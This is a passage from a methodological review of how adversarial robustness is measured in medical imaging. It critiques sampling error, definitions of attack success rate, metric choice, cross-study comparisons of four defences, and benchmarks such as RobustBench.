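On two-class Messidor, the MART network classifies 132 of the 240 test images correctly without an attack. Under AutoAttack, it gets 131 right at 1/255 and 2/255, 126 at 4/255 and 118 at 8/255. If the test set has the same mix of grades as the full dataset, about 129 of its images show retinopathy, so a network that always answered "retinopathy" would get about 129 right. A network that gave nearly every image that answer would produce a similarly flat curve close to that score.

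The network is not constant, since at least 14 of its predictions change by the time the perturbation reaches 8/255. How close it is to constant cannot be determined from the published scores, because Dong and colleagues drew the test images at random and do not list them. If the two classes are grade 0 and all other grades, the larger class would usually make up between 50% and 60% of a random draw. With the *CANet* grouping, it would usually make up about 53% to 64%.

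Knowing the exact share would not be enough either, because a network that predicts both diagnoses could also get 132 images right. A confusion matrix, which counts the predicted diagnoses for each true diagnosis, would show whether the network predicts both.

The same doubt applies to the melanoma defences of Xu and colleagues. Standard adversarial training scored exactly what a model would score by giving every image the same label, according to the class counts in *Knowledge-aware Deep Framework for Collaborative Skin Lesion Segmentation and Melanoma Recognition* (2021). The best defence classified only ten more images correctly.

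### Sampling error

A score of 45% on 240 images has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.3 percentage points, which reflects how much the score might change with another random set of test images. The five defended Wide-ResNets score within 3.6 points of each other on four-grade Messidor at 8/255, so their order is uncertain.

When two networks classify the same images, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting only the images that exactly one of them gets right. If the networks are equally good, five such images would all favour the same network in about 6% of comparisons, so a gap of fewer than six images (2.5 percentage points on 240 images) cannot be significant at the usual 5% level.

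Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Multi-Perturbations training beats PGD training on ResNet-18 by 0.6 points on two-class Messidor and 1.5 points on four-grade Messidor. Neither gain can be significant on one set of 240 images. MART leads PGD training by 20 images on the four-grade task, which is probably a real difference, even though both networks score below a classifier that always gives the same answer.

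The interval does not account for differences between training runs. Some of the survey's scores do not correspond to a whole number of images out of 240, so they may be averages over several runs, but the tables give no spread. Both problems are severe in a small study, such as the HopSkipJumpAttack tests on five images per dataset.

Duplicate images can also affect the score. Messidor's website lists corrections that remove 13 duplicates, but Dong and colleagues used all 1,200 images. In a random split with 80% for training, each pair of duplicates has a 32% chance of being divided between the training and test sets. So about four test images probably had a copy in the training set, which could change accuracy by up to 1.7 percentage points.

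### Five success rates from one attack

Xu and colleagues report the fooling rate, which counts every changed label. On a two-class task, it therefore includes images that the model had misclassified and the attack switched to the correct label.

Their melanoma results are detailed enough to count these images. The reported clean accuracy is 87.5%, but PGD reduced accuracy to zero while changing only 85.5% of the labels. At most 85.5% of the attacked images (324 of 379) can therefore have been classified correctly before the attack. The other results for this network fit the same count.

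Under GAP with a limit of 7, the network classified 114 images correctly, and 270 labels differed from those before the attack. GAP must therefore have caused errors on 240 of the 324 images that the network had originally classified correctly, and corrected its labels for 30 others. The table shows this result under different definitions of success.

| Definition | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
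| Newly wrong images, as a share of those right before the attack | 240 / 324 | 74.1% |
| Changed labels, as a share of all images | 270 / 379 | 71.2% |
| All images wrong after the attack | 265 / 379 | 69.9% |
| Fall in accuracy, relative to clean accuracy | 210 / 324 | 64.8% |
| Newly wrong images, as a share of all images | 240 / 379 | 63.3% |

The first definition best measures the attack, because it leaves out images that the network had already misclassified. Xu and colleagues note that the formal definition of an adversarial example requires a correctly classified original. Dong and colleagues report the value under the fourth definition beside each accuracy for their undefended networks.

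A constant classifier gets a perfect attack success rate of 0% under every definition except the third. The third is also flawed, because it gives a positive rate even if the attack does nothing.

### Is attack success unrelated to distortion?

Curl and colleagues used the third definition. They tested 3,500 configurations, each combining a dataset, a budget, an attack, a network on which they computed the adversarial examples and a network on which they tested them. The success rate had a correlation of −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with L2 distance, which all measure image change. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. They conclude that success and distortion are separate properties and that robustness studies need to report both.

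The study's design could have produced these low correlations even if larger changes do more damage. The networks had never learned the diagnoses, and the study reports no clean accuracy. If a network guessed at random, the attack success rate would be 89% before any attack on the nine classes of PathMNIST, the study's tissue dataset, and 80% on the five classes of its retinal dataset.

The transferred attacks also suggest that many of the errors existed before the attack. On convolutional networks, their success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255, whereas transferred attacks normally succeed more often with a larger budget. In the survey's three-class skin task, for example, the undefended network's accuracy under transferred PGD was 58.5% at 1/255 and 38.5% at 8/255.

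Pooling the datasets further weakens the correlation between attack success and SSIM. For transferred attacks on convolutional networks, average success was 52.8% on chest X-rays and 95.4% on skin images, a far larger difference than between budgets. The correlation was also weak within each dataset, at most 0.125 in absolute value, but this is expected when success hardly changes with the budget.

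The 3,500 configurations contain at most 980 distinct distortion measurements, because Curl and colleagues measured distortion once for each set of adversarial images and reused the result for every target network. PSNR and L2 are the same measurement on different scales when all images have the same size, so their rank correlation of −1.0 was guaranteed.

Reporting distortion alongside success is still good advice, since two attacks with the same success rate can change an image by very different amounts. To find out whether distortion and success are related, researchers would need networks trained for the diagnoses and budgets small enough for some attacks to fail. They would also need to count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

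### Scores for unbalanced data

Classifiers with similar accuracy can find very different numbers of melanomas, as two leading entries in the 2017 skin challenge did. In separating melanoma from other lesions, one had a sensitivity (the share of melanomas it found) of 73.5% and a specificity (the share of other lesions it cleared) of 85.1%. The other had a sensitivity of 10.3% and a specificity of 99.8%. Their accuracies work out at 82.8% and 82.3%, but the first found 86 of the 117 melanomas and the second found 12. A classifier that always answered "not melanoma" would have an accuracy of 80.5%.

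However, the second entry had learned to recognise melanoma. Its AUC was 0.856, compared with 0.868 for the first, so it ranked the images almost as well but had a badly placed decision threshold. Codella and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the entries on AUC and on specificity at fixed sensitivities of 82%, 89% and 95%.

**Balanced accuracy** is useful when every diagnosis matters equally. It averages the accuracy for each class, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% with two classes, 33% with three and 25% with four. The evaluator can use the ordinary untargeted attack, because each image is still scored as right or wrong on its own. But rare classes make the result less precise. A Messidor test set of 240 images would contain about 30 in grade 1, and an accuracy of 50% on those has a confidence interval of plus or minus 18 points.

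**Per-class sensitivity** is better when one error is much worse than the others. The evaluator should choose the decision threshold on clean validation images, keep it fixed and attack only the images that show the disease. An untargeted attack on a four-grade retinopathy model succeeds if it changes "severe" to "moderate", although the patient would probably still see a specialist. An attack meant to measure missed disease should therefore target grade 0 (no retinopathy). The evaluator should also attack the healthy images, pushing them towards a disease prediction, and measure specificity, because a model that always predicts disease has perfect sensitivity.

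**AUC** is the most useful of these scores when hospitals may choose different thresholds. A model that gives every image the same score has an AUC of 0.5. To find the lowest AUC, the attack has to lower the disease score of every diseased image and raise that of every healthy one as far as the budget allows. It must continue after the predicted label changes, since a larger shift can still reverse the ranking of more pairs of diseased and healthy patients. Standard AutoAttack is a poor choice because its later attacks skip images that an earlier attack has already caused the model to misclassify.

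On chest X-rays, the survey's PGD-trained network has an AUC of 71.4% on clean images, 53.1% under PGD at 4/255 and 35.5% at 8/255. Giving every image the same score would yield an AUC of 50%, so the network is barely better than that at 4/255 and worse at 8/255. These figures are averages over 14 findings, and attacking one finding at a time could lower each finding's AUC further.

Constant answers are less of a problem for segmentation scores, because a model that never outlines a lesion has a Dice score of 0 on every image that contains one.

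## When can two published defences be compared?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the model with the higher score may be less robust. Suppose attacks leave model A with 40% accuracy and model B with 55%. If the attack on A found nearly every adversarial example and the attack on B missed many, B could have the lower robust accuracy.

We can be certain which model is more robust only when one model's proven lower bound is above the other's upper bound. A certificate that B keeps at least 42% would be enough if it covered the same test images and every change A's attacker could make.

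None of the four medical studies compared below has such a proof. Ranking their defences requires assuming that the attacks overestimate each model's robustness by about the same amount. This assumption is most plausible when the models face the same attack on the same images and use the same kind of defence. It can still fail, as it did for the HAT network under PGD.

### Four medical defences side by side

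The table compares the defence from *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging* with three others from earlier sections. Each study used a different one of the eight attacks listed in the survey, although Xu and colleagues ran GAP only on undefended models.

| | Park and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Almalik and colleagues |
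|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Detector and image-cleaning network | Two forms of adversarial training | Sign-activation networks | Vote between a transformer and five added classifiers |
| Task | Brain segmentation | Melanoma, retinopathy, 14 chest findings | Three two-class tasks | Tuberculosis, retinopathy (both two-class) |
| Data | 35 MRI volumes from OASIS, cut into slices | ISIC, Messidor, ChestX-ray14 | BraTS18, children's chest X-rays, colorectal tissue | 7,000 chest X-rays, 3,662 retinal photographs |
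| Images attacked | **Not stated** | 22,433 X-rays; **others not stated** | 5 per dataset | 10% and 20% of the data |
| Attack on the defence | DAG | PGD | HopSkipJumpAttack | FGSM, Basic Iterative Method, PGD, AutoPGD, Carlini-Wagner |
| Norm | **Not stated** | L∞ | L2 | L∞; L2 for Carlini-Wagner |
| Budget | **Not stated** | 4/255 | None | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, **scale not stated**; none for Carlini-Wagner |
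| Iterations | **Not stated** | 4, **step size not stated** | 10 runs of up to 100, **queries not stated** | Up to 4,000 for Carlini-Wagner; "default" for the rest |
| Attacker's access | Undefended model | Probably the defended model, **not stated** | Predicted labels | Undefended transformer |
| Metric | Dice, detection AUC | Accuracy | Smallest L2 distance found; accuracy on images made for other models | Accuracy, detection AUC |
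| Also missing | Clean Dice with the defence; treatment of rejected images | Clean accuracy with the defence | Pixel scale | AutoPGD software |

Some of these omissions could change a score greatly. Park and colleagues' detector rejects suspicious images and passes the rest to the segmentation model. The paper does not explain how the rejected images count towards the score. Suppose the detector rejects 90 of 100 attacked scans and the model has an average Dice of 0.80 on the other ten. The average Dice is 0.80 if the rejected scans are excluded, 0.08 if each counts as 0, and 0.98 if each counts as 1.

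Almalik and colleagues ran AutoPGD with default settings but did not say which software they used, so readers cannot tell whether the attack ran for 10 iterations or 100.

The number of test images is also unclear. Ten percent of the X-rays is 700 images, but the published accuracies are consistent with 690. Twenty percent of the retinal photographs is about 732, but most of the scores are consistent with 720. Both 690 and 720 are multiples of 30, so the test code may have processed images in batches of 30 and dropped the last incomplete batch.

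### Does any ordering follow?

Xu and Almalik are the most comparable studies because both report accuracy on retinal images under PGD with an L∞ budget. The best defence in Xu has 34.0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). SEViT, the defence in Almalik, has 77.4% at 0.01 and 77.6% at 0.03.

This gap of more than 40 points does not show that SEViT is more robust. SEViT's attacker knew nothing about its five added classifiers, while Xu and colleagues probably attacked the defended network itself. SEViT also had only two classes to separate and was tested on a different set of photographs. The two studies' chest X-ray scores are also hard to compare, because one study tested for 14 findings and the other only for tuberculosis.

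The average AUC for detecting adversarial images is 98.1% for Park and colleagues' best detector and 93% for Almalik and colleagues' SEViT on multi-step and Carlini-Wagner attacks that had fooled the transformer. Almalik and colleagues found that larger perturbations were easier to detect, but Park and colleagues do not give the size of theirs. The higher AUC could therefore come from larger perturbations instead of a better detector.

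Yang and Almalik both classified chest X-rays into two classes and used an L2 attack without a budget, but the distances cannot be compared because Almalik and colleagues report only accuracy for that attack. They also made the attack images on the undefended transformer, so any distances would have applied to that model rather than SEViT. Both studies also report accuracy on attack images made for another model, but Yang and colleagues do not give the number of images, and the changes differ greatly in size.

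Yang and Xu both report accuracy on adversarial images, but Yang and colleagues used images made for other models, while Xu and colleagues probably attacked the defended network itself. Yang's distances can be converted to accuracy at an L2 budget, but the estimate would be very rough with only five images per dataset, and Xu and colleagues used an L∞ budget.

Park and Yang both used brain MRI, but Park's model outlines brain structures, while Yang's classifies slices by whether they contain a tumour. Park and Xu differ in task, data, attack and metric. None of the six pairs of defences can be ranked from the published results.

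Comparisons within a single paper are safer than comparisons across papers. Xu and colleagues tested three forms of adversarial training on the same retinal images with the same attack, four-step PGD, and Misclassification-Aware training scored highest. This result supports a ranking under that attack, but a stronger attack could change the ranking.

### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for evaluating defences that groups mistakes by severity. The most serious group includes leaving part of the defence out of the attack. They see no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it, which is how Park and Almalik both tested theirs.

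The same group asks for clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues report it only for their undefended networks, so a reader cannot tell how much the defence lowers it. For a defence that rejects images, the checklist includes a curve of clean accuracy against the rejection threshold.

In Almalik and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, the Carlini-Wagner attack left an undefended transformer with 47.8% accuracy. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should eventually reduce accuracy to 0%. They set the weight of the attack's error term to 2, which may have been too low if the software did not then adjust it. SEViT's 93.6% accuracy under the same attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

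Carlini and colleagues also have advice on comparing defences:

- Compare defences under the same threat model, using the worst result for each image over all attacks. A finding that A wins against one attack and B against another is not useful.
- Quote the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for an earlier defence. If later work reduced a claimed 99% to 80%, the figure to quote is 80%.
- Release the code and the exact trained model. When three of the field's researchers re-examined published defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them.

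They warn against using the checklist as a pass/fail test, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not satisfy them all. The checklist was still in use in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cited it and described AutoAttack as a response to it.

### How RobustBench compares defences

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides public leaderboards for natural images that remove many of these differences. Each leaderboard uses the same dataset, norm and budget for every model, such as CIFAR-10 with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The organisers run AutoAttack on weights that each model's authors supply. They can temporarily list a model without its weights, but mark the result as unverified.

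If another attack lowers a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy in a separate column. It also shows each model's architecture and whether it used extra training data, because extra data gives a clear advantage.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The top model in a 2021 version of that leaderboard had 66.58%. Readers can compare the two figures because both come from the same test.

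RobustBench makes defences easier to compare partly by excluding those that are hard to test. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation during prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences which break these rules often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

Of the four medical defences, only the adversarially trained networks of Xu and colleagues clearly fit RobustBench's rules. The sign networks and SEViT's majority vote have zero gradients almost everywhere. Park and colleagues' defence protects a segmentation model and can reject an image, while RobustBench covers only classifiers that always output a class. A medical leaderboard with the same rules would leave out many detection and pre-processing defences.

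RobustBench reports clean accuracy for the defended model but not for an undefended equivalent. Bunzel added this comparison and found that the defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 averaged 7.6 percentage points lower clean accuracy than undefended networks of the same or a related architecture. About half of the architecture matches across the four leaderboards were approximate. Medical researchers can avoid this problem by training the undefended network on their own data.

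### Does a standard test invite defences tuned to it?

A designer who can run the standard test during development can keep changing a defence until its score rises. Some of those changes may raise the score by exploiting a weakness in the attacks, without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk and invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

They also added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests that the gradient attacks missed something. The defence with a jumping output from the AutoAttack section shows why this warning is useful. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy, but Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced this to 7.4%, well below the AutoAttack score.

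A defence that defeats both Square Attack and the gradient attacks does not trigger the warning, so the safeguard depends on people willing to attack other groups' models. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on submitted attacks and received too few. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. The organisers of a medical benchmark would probably need to carry out adaptive attacks themselves.

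A common test such as AutoAttack is better than none, even though designers can tune a defence to it. Without a common test, they can still tune the defence to an attack, and they can also choose one weaker than AutoAttack. After the common test, researchers can use adaptive attacks to look for weaknesses it missed. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues built such attacks by studying the paper and source code for each of 13 defences.

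*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD rather than AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all its undefended models to below 10% accuracy, leaving little difference between them. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

Smaller perturbation budgets would solve the first problem without weakening the search. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, runs AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Easy detection matters when the defence includes a detector, which the attack should then try to evade. Resolution is a real problem for medical comparisons because researchers often resize the same scans differently.

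### Shared medical benchmarks

Dong and colleagues released the code for their benchmark, but it covers only adversarial training. They also do not list their randomly chosen test images, so a new defence evaluated on another random split would be tested on different images.

For three-dimensional segmentation, Malik and colleagues compared six networks on four datasets and released their code and robust models. Their main score is the average change in Dice under attack. On abdominal CT scans, SwinUNETR lost less than UNETR under PGD (23.1 points against 24.5) but more under the frequency attack (53.8 against 45.9).

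A model can lose less Dice than others under attack and still produce a worse segmentation. On heart MRI, UNETR had the smallest drop under PGD, 54.1 points, but it also had the lowest clean score. Subtracting the drop from the clean score leaves about 22 points for UNETR and 25 for each of the two Mamba-based networks. A benchmark therefore needs to report the remaining Dice as well as the drop.

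Xu and colleagues propose Robust-Benchmark, a set of noisy, blurred and tilted images, as a general test. It contains 14 kinds of image change at five levels of severity. None of these changes is designed to fool the model, so the results cannot replace a test under attack.

MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical image datasets, makes it easier for researchers to use the same data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* runs AutoAttack at 4/255 on five MedMNIST datasets, while *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* averages results from FGSM and short PGD attacks on seven. Because the attacks differ, the two papers' scores are not comparable even where the datasets overlap.

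*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) provides a general tool that could help with segmentation. The tool runs FGSM, PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD through one interface and retrieves stored results when someone has already run the same test. It works with the datasets in the open-source library mmsegmentation, including several sets of retinal photographs with labelled blood vessels.

### What a fair comparison needs

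To find out whether SEViT or Misclassification-Aware training makes a retinopathy classifier more robust, a researcher would train the same transformer with each method on the same training images, then evaluate both on the same test set. The released code and weights are only a starting point because the original teams used different photographs and networks.

The test set has to be large enough to show a difference. If the two models disagree on 20% of the images, the test set needs about 620 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points. The 240 Messidor images in the survey's benchmark would be too few, but either of SEViT's test sets would be large enough.

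Both models also need the same image preparation, because a small detail can greatly change the results. Park and colleagues' best detector had an average AUC of 98.1% when the code moved the zero-frequency component to the centre of the image, but 53.2% without this step, even though it only rearranges the same values. If two defences need different preparation, the attack should change the stored image and include each model's full preparation.

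The researcher would then run the same attacks, including one that needs no gradients, on each model at several budgets. An adaptive attack on SEViT would use a loss covering all six classifiers and be designed to produce at least four wrong votes. The adversarially trained model would need a similarly thorough attack, such as a long AutoPGD run with several losses and restarts. At each budget, an image would count as correct for a model only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

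### The least a paper should report

A reader needs the following to repeat a test or compare its result with another:

- The trained weights, with code that includes the image preparation and the defence.
- A list of the test images, with the number in each class.
- The norm, every budget, the pixel scale and the image size at the point where the attacker makes the change.
- The software version, loss, number of steps, step size, restarts and queries for each attack, as far as they apply.
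- The parts of the defence that the attacker could see, and the parts that the attack's loss covered.
- Clean scores for the defended model and an undefended one trained on the same data.
- The result for each image under each attack and budget, including any rejection. For an attack without a budget, this is the distance.

The last item takes little space, with 5,760 entries for 240 images, six attacks and four budgets. A reader can use these entries to calculate the worst case over all attacks and the attack success rate under any definition in use, and to test whether the difference between two defences is larger than sampling error.
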